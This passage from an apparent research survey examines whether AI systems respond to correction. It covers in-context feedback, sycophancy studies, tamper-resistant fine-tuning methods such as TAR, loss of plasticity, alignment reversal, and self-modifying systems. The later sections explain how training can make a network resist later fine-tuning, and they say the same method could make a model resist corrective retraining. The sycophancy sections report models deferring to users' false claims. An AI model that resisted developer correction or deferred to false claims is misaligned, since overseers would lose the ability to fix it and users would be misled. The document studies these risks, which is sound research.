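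Small models have produced conflicting results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched flipped labels on two sets of film reviews 51.6 and 52.6 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on some tasks. Pretraining probably ties some labels to their inputs more tightly than others.

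These experiments rule out the simplest selection account, in which examples only identify the usual task. They don't prove that the model learned something new, because "give the opposite label" may have been a task in its pretraining data. That would fit the Bayesian account, in which an ideal learner can still identify a task that was very rare in training.

### Near-perfect corrections

A model given a list of flipped labels has to infer that it should change its answers. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested explicit corrections instead. After a solver model attempted a problem, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained what was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. Its feedback was meant to leave out the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The solver then tried again, up to ten times.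 The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, tested on nine sets of problems.

Every solver improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, then leveled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best solvers were 15 to 25 percent below target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

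Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5 percent on GPQA with detailed feedback. When told only that its answer was wrong, it scored 10.6 points lower, leaving about 14 percent of the questions unsolved after ten rounds. GPQA questions have four options, so crossing off each rejected option would have solved all of them within four attempts. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stuck to one or two options throughout. A model that alternates between two options does act on the feedback, unlike one that repeats a single option, but it then returns to an answer already marked wrong.

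Depending on the problem set, a classifier model attributed between 63 and 100 percent of Claude 3.7's remaining errors to resistance to clear feedback. Human annotators agreed with it in 96 percent of the cases they checked. But "resistance" here covers any failure to put good feedback into effect, including when a solver accepts a correction and then makes a new arithmetic slip, which is a problem of skill rather than responsiveness. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect with feedback. When the digits had to follow the rules of base 16, no solver scored above 20 percent. The unfamiliar rules clashed with a well-practiced procedure, but they also made the problems harder and the feedback less accurate, so resistance may not be the only cause of the low scores.

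Jiang and colleagues found no link between a solver's resistance to feedback and its confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps required. Making the answers more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. These solvers date from early 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

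### Recognizing counterevidence without acting on it

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) later tested whether models detect a conflict that they then fail to act on. The researchers generated conversations about invented words so that no model could rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might be told that zorbs normally glow and that Pim is a zorb, and conclude that Pim glows. It is then told that Pim is an exception. After each update, the researchers asked whether the conclusion still held and whether the update had strengthened or weakened it.

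GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4 percent of the updates that defeated its conclusion as weakening it, but revised the conclusion in only 20.3 percent of these cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent. GPT-5.1 was the most one-sided, answering correctly after about 97 percent of the updates that supported its conclusion and after 3.5 percent of those that defeated it.

The correct labels are weaker evidence than they seem that the models recognized the conflict. When the researchers asked about the update's effect before the main question, the share of correct labels fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent for Gemma 4 31B and from 80.3 to 41.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. Answering the main question seems to have helped these models identify the conflict, even when they answered it wrongly.

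Extended thinking reduced the gap between Qwen3-32B's accuracy on supporting and defeating updates from 67 points to about 1. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a 67-point gap on the same problems, although its gap vanished on problems about categories and subcategories. Reasoning can therefore let a model act on counterevidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

### Rewards written as numbers

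In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each response, then prompted them again with all their earlier responses and scores. The responses improved as this record grew, and the researchers concluded that language models carry out reinforcement learning in context.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether the scores caused the improvement. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text-based science game, and varied only the scores. The records showed true scores, reversed scores that made the best attempt seem the worst, random scores, or no scores. In all four conditions, the model did better than it did without a record, by almost the same amount. Reversed scores reduced the improvement only slightly.

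They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each of 30 problems from each programming set, again with different scores. The true scores beat random scores, reversed scores and no record at all in only 14 of 360 cases. Ties counted against the true scores, so this count probably understates their effect.

A further measurement shows that the scores did affect the model. Including an attempt in the record raised the log-probability of producing that attempt again by up to 0.416 per token. Adding a score changed the log-probability by at most 0.058, or 14 percent as much. Scores pushed in the right direction, with high scores making repetition more likely and low scores making it less likely, but their effect was too small to outweigh the model's tendency to repeat what was already in the context. Labeling every attempt a failure lowered the share of answers that repeated one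 of them from 30.5 percent to about 27 percent. Telling the model not to repeat them left the share at about 30 percent.

The form of the feedback mattered more. When the researchers replaced the attempts and scores with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the share fell to about 12 percent, below the 16.3 percent with no record. Pretraining may explain the difference, because in most text a passage is a good guide to what comes next, and a number beside it seldom means "do less of this". Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, and the scores might influence larger models more.

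Language models also tend to repeat losing choices in simple games with two options. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold, and ran each version of the game 200 times. When each planet held gold 25 percent of the time, the models, at their least random setting, changed planets after only 3 to 9 percent of losses. They did respond to early rewards. Nearly every run began on Planet X, but many settled on Planet Y, presumably after losses on X.

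In another version, X paid out 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. The models earned close to the maximum, but because they started on X anyway, a model that never used the rewards could have done equally well. The researchers also fitted a standard learning formula to the choices,

$$V \leftarrow V + A\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the chosen planet, $r$ is the reward and $A$ is the learning rate. The average rates were between 0.09 and 0.33. With $A = 0.2$, a planet valued at 0.75 would still be worth 0.25 after five losses in a row, more than an untried planet's starting value of 0. This suggests that the models would be slow to leave a planet that stopped paying, but the experiment never reversed the payouts.

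### When the rule reverses

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports an experiment on Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. One option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds swapped after 50 choices. On average, Centaur moved only weakly away from the option that had been better, and in some runs it didn't move away at all, although its training had included a similar task with several reversals.

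Other experiments show that networks can respond to reversals quickly. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), language models scored close to zero on the first trial after an unannounced switch, then recovered after that single error, as people did. This happened in sessions where they had inferred the task's structure; in other sessions they relearned each association gradually. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained transformers on sequences that changed abruptly, and the networks adapted about as well as the best possible method. Networks can therefore learn to respond to reversals if the outer loop contains enough of them.

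*AdaExploreBench* tests much newer models on a harder version of the problem (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). An agent in a simulated job, such as healthcare or finance, must choose one of four levels of intervention for each case. A hidden rule determines the best choice, and the agent can test invented cases to work it out. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a third reverses. The table gives a performance score (0 for random choices, 100 for the best possible), the number of earlier tests the agent repeated after the change, and a score out of 100 for identifying what had changed.

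| Model | Performance | Tests repeated | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

The six models that had learned anything useful before the change scored an average of 27 points lower right after it. By the end, each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. Many agents had not detected the change. In 36 percent of the episodes that Wang, Lai and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule the same way before and after. Requiring more tests didn't help, probably because the agents chose uninformative tests.

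Agents missed reversals more often than replacements. In 17.7 percent of episodes, they identified the replaced factor but missed the reversed one, and the opposite happened in 4.1 percent. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after it. The benchmark also removes past cases and choices from the context and leaves only their payoffs, which makes any change harder to detect.

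In other tests, agents could see clear signs of the change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time, and switched the working group without notice. Every failed call returned an error. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 completed 87 percent of its turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39 percent. GPT-5.5 did this mostly by calling several groups at once, and only a quarter of its calls went to the working group.

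Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that succeeded and to try another after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every switch went to the working group of tools, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. These two models could evidently use the error messages, but by default they didn't choose tools based on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

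GPT-5 showed a similar delay in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). After its goal stopped being the best one, it kept pursuing that goal longer than people did, but once it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people.

Few experiments can show whether a model adopts a new rule and then returns to the old one. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed several times, as the instructions had warned. Errors that followed the old rule didn't become less frequent the longer the new rule was in force. The models may never have adopted the new rule, or they may have adopted it and repeatedly returned to the old one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) offers a way to distinguish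 these cases by counting only the errors a model makes after three correct answers in a row under the new rule.

### Giving way to wrong feedback

A model that changed its answer after every objection would pass most of these tests, but it would be useless to anyone who might be mistaken. The tendency to defer to a user's false belief is called sycophancy. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures whether a model can tell good suggestions from bad ones with the score

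$$S = U - F_w$$

where $U$ is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a correct suggestion, and $F_w$ is the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. The score alone can mislead. A stubborn model with $U = 0.3$ and $F_w = 0.1$ scores 0.2, and so does a pliable one with $U = 0.9$ and $F_w = 0.7$.

Shapira and colleagues found that current models differ mostly in how readily they change their answers. They took factual questions, added a claim that conflicted with the model's own answer, and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source such as a textbook. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78 percent of the time and the credible source's 98 percent. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and the credible source's 27 percent. Measuring only resistance to users would strongly favor Opus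 5, even though it also rejected most of the claims attributed to credible sources.

Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to follow credible sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The declines in sycophancy and in following sources were closely correlated (0.87 among the commercial models). When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy from open models, the models also responded less to reliable corrections. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, so the prospect of pleasing the user probably wasn't the main cause.

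Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows that the length of the reply can decide whether an objection does good or harm. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then faced the same objection, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether they were right or wrong. If $a$ is a model's initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, the objection changes accuracy by

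$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66 percent of questions correctly. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The objection contained no information about the answer, so the gain came from the model reconsidering the question. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that written reasoning protects right answers from pressure more than it protects wrong ones.

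The formula implies that an empty objection raises accuracy only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. A more accurate model therefore has to correct its errors at a higher rate relative to the rate at which it abandons right answers. The first rate must be more than about twice the second at 66 percent accuracy, and more than 19 times the second at 95 percent.

Lee also tried to suppress sycophancy by altering Qwen3-4B's internal signals while it answered without reasoning. The strongest setting cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Without reasoning, the model seems to have had a single tendency to change its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

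Some of the newest models withstand wrong objections well. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems, each with a student's claim that the solution was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. But this part of the test contained only correct solutions, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) avoids that problem by putting a user's unsupported claim and a passage of evidence in the same prompt, each pointing to a different answer. The model's reply shows whether it kept its original answer, gave in to the user or followed the evidence.

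## Can training make a network hard to change by later training?

When a correction in the prompt or the reward fails, developers can still retrain the system's weights with ordinary gradient descent. Such retraining restored much of the adaptation that RL² and VariBAD lacked on unfamiliar goals. It works only if the weights respond to training, and some networks respond less than others. Researchers have trained networks to resist fine-tuning (further training of a finished network on a smaller dataset) for one chosen purpose. Very long training can also unintentionally slow all later learning. Language models, by contrast, are easy to correct, but the corrections are also easily lost.

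### Same output, different response to training

A network's present behavior doesn't reveal how it will respond to training. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, $uv$, and training should raise it to 1. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = (uv-1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (uv-1)\,u$$

If $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the output is 0, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it above 0.5 in six steps. If both weights are 0.001, the output is also nearly 0, but each gradient is tiny because the other weight is tiny, so the same training takes about 70 steps. If both weights were exactly 0, the output would never change.

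MAML's outer loop can distinguish such starting points because it scores the network after a few gradient steps. Reversing the sign of that score makes the loop optimize for weights from which those steps hardly help.

### Blocking one task

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to publish a model that other people could use for its intended purpose but could not easily adapt to a known harmful one. In the inner loop of their method, a simulated adversary fine-tunes a copy of the network on the blocked task for $K$ steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights $\theta$ by

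$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{blocked}}(\theta_k) \Big)$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps of fine-tuning. The minus sign inside the bracket makes the outer loop raise the loss that the adversary ends up with, while the first term preserves performance on the wanted task. The adversary also learns its own step size and output layer, so the network can't succeed merely because the adversary chose them badly.

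This objective has a loophole. On a task with two possible answers, a network that always gives the wrong one has a very high loss, but anyone could recover the right answers by flipping its output. Henderson and colleagues therefore compute the loss only after the adversary has readjusted the network's outputs.

The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short biographies with all pronouns changed to "they" and "their". The network had to stay able to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers then ran 50 fine-tuning trials of up to 1,000 steps and took the best result. Even in that trial, the network learned to identify gender no better than a network with random weights. Meta-training with only 16 inner steps was enough to produce this resistance. An older method, which removes information from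 the current weights without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect once fine-tuning began.

The resistance was specific, since the network still learned professions well from a few examples. But its meta-training had included learning professions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could learn other tasks. The blocked network had also lost only the advantage that pretraining gives, and with enough data, even a network with random weights may learn the blocked task. Henderson and colleagues note that an adversary could escape the block by resetting parts of the network, though this would erase some of its pretraining.

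### Resistance in a larger model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard and minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

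$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model to remove the safeguard. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model keeps its other abilities. Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, and the outer loop ran for 750 steps. Backpropagating through every attack would take a lot of compute, so TAR computes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

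The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ determined how long the resistance lasted. When the outer loop was trained to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions after the attack worked better, and the model eventually resisted the attacker for all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on three subjects related to weapons. Guessing would score 25.

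| Subject | Original model | TAR | TAR after fine-tuning | Best other method after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Its resistance to fine-tuning was much weaker when the safeguard was refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training.

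TAR resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less reliably when it hadn't been trained against them. Its resistance can therefore fail outside its meta-training distribution, just as a learned update rule can. Tamirisa and colleagues could fix particular weaknesses by adding the missing kind of attack to the training, but they had to know about that attack first.

Later tests have been less favorable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five with special defenses, one of which was trained with TAR. At least one kind of tampering succeeded on every model while leaving most of its abilities intact. The paper also cites a review of the field, which found that developers often report defenses that resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best resist several hundred. *On Evaluating the Durability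 of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also warns against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data. The resulting model is hard to misuse because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which is different from being insensitive to training.

The blocked task in these objectives does not have to be harmful, so the same outer loop could make a model resist training that would correct it. However, the tests suggest that such resistance would take a lot of resources to build and would be hard to extend to every kind of retraining a developer might try.

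### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become harder to train even when the training objective doesn't reward this. In continual learning research, "loss of plasticity" means a network gets worse at learning new things the longer it trains. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. This use of "plasticity" is also separate from the synaptic rules discussed earlier.

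In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two classes of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training images. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. At first, the network classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little or no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

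In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the earlier images still available. Its previous training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. By the end, the network was 5 percent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

The problem can arise even if the task never changes. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every attempt. The ground and the reward function stayed the same throughout, but an agent's experience changes as its behavior does.

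These failures coincided with changes inside the networks. Many units became dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In a common type of network, a unit that is never active passes back no gradient, so further training can't reactivate it. The remaining active units became more alike, which left fewer distinct features to use in learning new tasks. The weights also kept growing, so an update of a given size changed them proportionally less.

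Some popular techniques, including Adam, made the loss of plasticity worse. Pulling all weights slightly toward zero often reduced it. The most effective remedy was the researchers' own, continual backpropagation, which replaces the least useful units during training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$s \leftarrow 0.99\, s + 0.01\, |h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

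where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 has a current contribution of 0.15. The unit with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network before it has learned something useful. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, since they all start with a score of zero. In one layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and largely prevented it in the ant, where the researchers also kept the weights small.

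This insensitivity affected whatever the network had to learn next. The image experiments gave every task the same amount of training, so they don't show how many extra steps would have made up the difference. But if units can no longer receive a gradient, more of the same training may not help, while replacing a few units or starting again does.

### Do language models lose plasticity?

The networks in those experiments were much smaller than modern language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

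Practice on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. A model with $P$ parameters, not counting its word embeddings, reached this turning point after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts that the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both predictions go far beyond the sizes tested.

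Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that the predictions agree with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). There, models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. The paper's theory predicts the worst results when the fine-tuning task matches pretraining poorly, as an unfamiliar correction could well do. But the paper also describes such models as increasingly fragile when their parameters change, so some of the decline may come from damage to existing abilities rather than a failure to respond to the new data.

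So far, the measured effect in language models is mild. The models still learned Vietnamese, and the slowdown was small enough that differences between the languages they had just practiced could hide it. The slowdown also appeared in three small models trained on a mix of all eight languages, so it doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Its cause is unclear. The share of dormant units, the size of the weights and the behavior of the attention layers all changed during training, but none tracked the slowdown in every model.

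### Corrections that don't last

A correction can also fail because later training undoes it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behavior. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off, which they interpret as a return to the behavior learned in pretraining. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

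Ji and colleagues explain this with a theory that treats a model as compressing all its training data together. If the pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the fine-tuning data, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Since $k$ is usually very large, the fine-tuned behavior disappears first. The proof assumes the data follows a particular kind of distribution, which they name as the theory's main limitation.

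Ji and colleagues also argue that models resist fine-tuning in the first place. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones and the reverse. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions used different training answers, so part of the gap may have arisen because the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

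In the reversal experiments, 2,000 examples or fewer were enough to reverse the effect of much larger datasets. The weights were responding strongly to the latest feedback, so the experiments don't show insensitivity to training. If pretraining does pull the weights in one direction, it makes a correction less durable but doesn't prevent anyone from repeating it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behavior can be just as short-lived. When they fine-tuned models on harmful or incorrect advice and then on good advice, the misbehavior dropped sharply within a few steps. In their theory, part of this reversal comes from how narrow the model's current range of answers is. In the simplest version, the force pushing the model back grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next words. If four words are equally likely, the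 sum is $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.25$, and if only one is possible, it is 1.

Huang and colleagues taught models to give safe answers using datasets that ranged from a fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost this safe behavior faster during later training, even when that training consisted of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A developer could therefore make a correction last longer by expressing it in many ways.

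The earlier training also left a trace after the behavior had reverted. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behavior, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before, and then taught it again. The longer the first round of training lasted, the faster the models relearned. A pull toward pretraining doesn't explain this. Faster relearning makes a lost correction quicker to restore, but it also means that misbehavior can return quickly after a developer has apparently removed it. The experiments used 8,192 examples per stage, and the researchers caution that their theory may not hold at industrial scale.

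*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that examples with large gradients, where the new data differs most from the model's predictions, do more than others to undo a correction. Leaving them out might protect an earlier correction, but it could also make the model harder to correct again, because feedback about a serious mistake would tend to produce large gradients too.

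### Could the resistance arise by itself?

The work on blocked tasks shows that a network can learn to be insensitive to a particular kind of training, but in each case the outer loop explicitly rewarded the network when fine-tuning failed. The standard objective for meta-learned update rules contains no such reward, and nobody retrains the rule from outside during the inner loop, so meta-training does not directly select for rules that are easier or harder to correct from outside.

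A meta-learned system could still become hard to retrain as a side effect of long meta-training, which might cause a general loss of plasticity, as long training does in other networks. That could explain why retraining RL² and VariBAD on unfamiliar dense navigation goals was mostly slower than training from scratch, but the agents' starting weights could also have been suited to other goals. Neither explanation implies that the agents had learned to resist correction, and none of these experiments found a meta-learned rule that had come to resist a specific correction without an objective that rewarded resistance.

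## Could systems that shape their own learning stop responding to correction?

Most of the update rules described so far stay fixed once meta-training ends. Some newer systems keep changing how they learn while they are in use, by setting their own learning rates, writing their own training data, or editing the notes and code that guide them. How such a system responds to a correction can therefore depend on changes it has already made to itself, and it could in principle lose its sensitivity to a kind of correction that never helped it on past tasks. The evidence supports parts of this argument, but the argument holds only if nobody can correct the system from outside, and developers of current systems usually can. Researchers have often measured how these systems drift toward unsafe behavior, but rarely whether they still respond to correction.

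### What these systems can change

Networks that rewrite their own weights date from the early 1990s. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, designed a recurrent network in which every connection has an address. Some of its output units choose an address, and another output, $\Delta$, sets how much to add to the weight there:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t) \rVert^2\big)$$

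Here $\text{mod}(t)$ is the chosen address, and $g$ is close to 1 for the weight at that address and close to 0 for all others. The network can change any weight this way, including the weights that choose the addresses. It receives its own errors through special input units, so feedback can influence the changes, but the formula doesn't require them to reduce the error. Gradient descent sets only the starting weights. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment and did not test it.

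Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version. At each step, a layer with weights $W$ turns its input into an output, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a learning rate $\beta$. It then looks up two values and changes its own weights:

$$\bar{v}_t = W_{t-1}\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\phi(q_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

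The functions $\phi$ and $\sigma$ keep numbers within a fixed range, and $\otimes$ combines two lists of numbers into a table of weight changes. $\bar{v}$ is what the layer currently returns for the key, and $v$ is the target. Suppose the layer returns 2, the target is 5 and the step size $\sigma(\beta)$ is 0.5. If the key selects a single column of weights, the layer will return 3.5 the next time it receives that key. In ordinary supervised learning, a label supplies the target, but here the layer computes the key, the target and the step size, and a label can affect them only as part of the input.

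Whether the layer learns from labels therefore depends on the starting weights that meta-training gave it. In one task, the network classified a stream of pictures from five classes and received each correct label one step late. Partway through, the stream switched from handwritten characters to photographs, and meta-training had included such switches. The network correctly classified 20.9 percent of the first photographs in each class, about the same as guessing, and 58 percent of the tenth.

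In many training configurations, however, the network never learned to use the labels properly. It apparently learned to give an unused label to any class that looked new, which raised its score a little, and then stopped improving. Irie and colleagues found this kind of training difficult for every type of network they tried, so self-modification may not have been the cause. Still, an outer loop can produce a network that makes little use of feedback even when it would help.

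*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends self-modification to a language model called HOPE. A standard transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes text, but HOPE has small networks inside a layer that change during processing. These networks generate the keys, the targets, the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Other blocks update at different frequencies. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow ones keep knowledge longer.

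A system that sets its own learning rate could barely respond to correction if it set the rate too low. Five updates close 97 percent of the gap to a fixed target at a learning rate of 0.5, but only 5 percent at 0.01. Irie and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their game-playing agents, whose learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. The practical problem so far has been instability. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) used self-referential weights to learn a series of tasks, and *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts HOPE's self-modifying part to images, had to add a method for controlling the learning rate to keep that part stable.

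*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, and fine-tuning on this text changes the model's weights. The outer loop then reinforces the self-edits that most improve the model's answers to questions about the passage when the passage is no longer shown. For visual puzzles, the self-edit also sets the learning rate and the number of training passes.

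Two rounds of the outer loop raised accuracy on the questions from 39.7 to 47.0 percent. Training on the passage alone had raised it only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent, so nearly everything the model learned reached its weights through text it had written. If someone supplied a correction as a passage and the self-edit left out the main point, the correction might hardly change the weights. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), still limits self-edits to training data and settings and uses a fixed procedure to update the weights.

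Many current systems leave the language model's weights unchanged and let an agent edit the text and code around it. The agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) modifies its own code, and in *Hyperagents* (2026) the agent can also modify the procedure that proposes its modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a software agent that rewrites its own tools during a job. How well this works depends on the model. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports that leading models differ sharply in how efficiently they turn experience into better performance on new tasks.

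Models also differ in when they stop changing themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, which are their standing instructions. Two Claude models declared the prompt finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in 11 percent of runs, and once continued for 101 rounds. The models worked only from their own test conversations, so the study doesn't show how a finished prompt affects a model's response to a user's correction.

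### An argument in four premises

The concern that such a system could stop responding to correction rests on four premises.

1. Selection keeps the changes that helped on past tasks.
2. Those tasks did not include the new kind of correction, or responding to it did not pay.
3. Nothing else keeps the system sensitive to that kind of correction.
4. The correction can reach the system only through the update rule it has learned.

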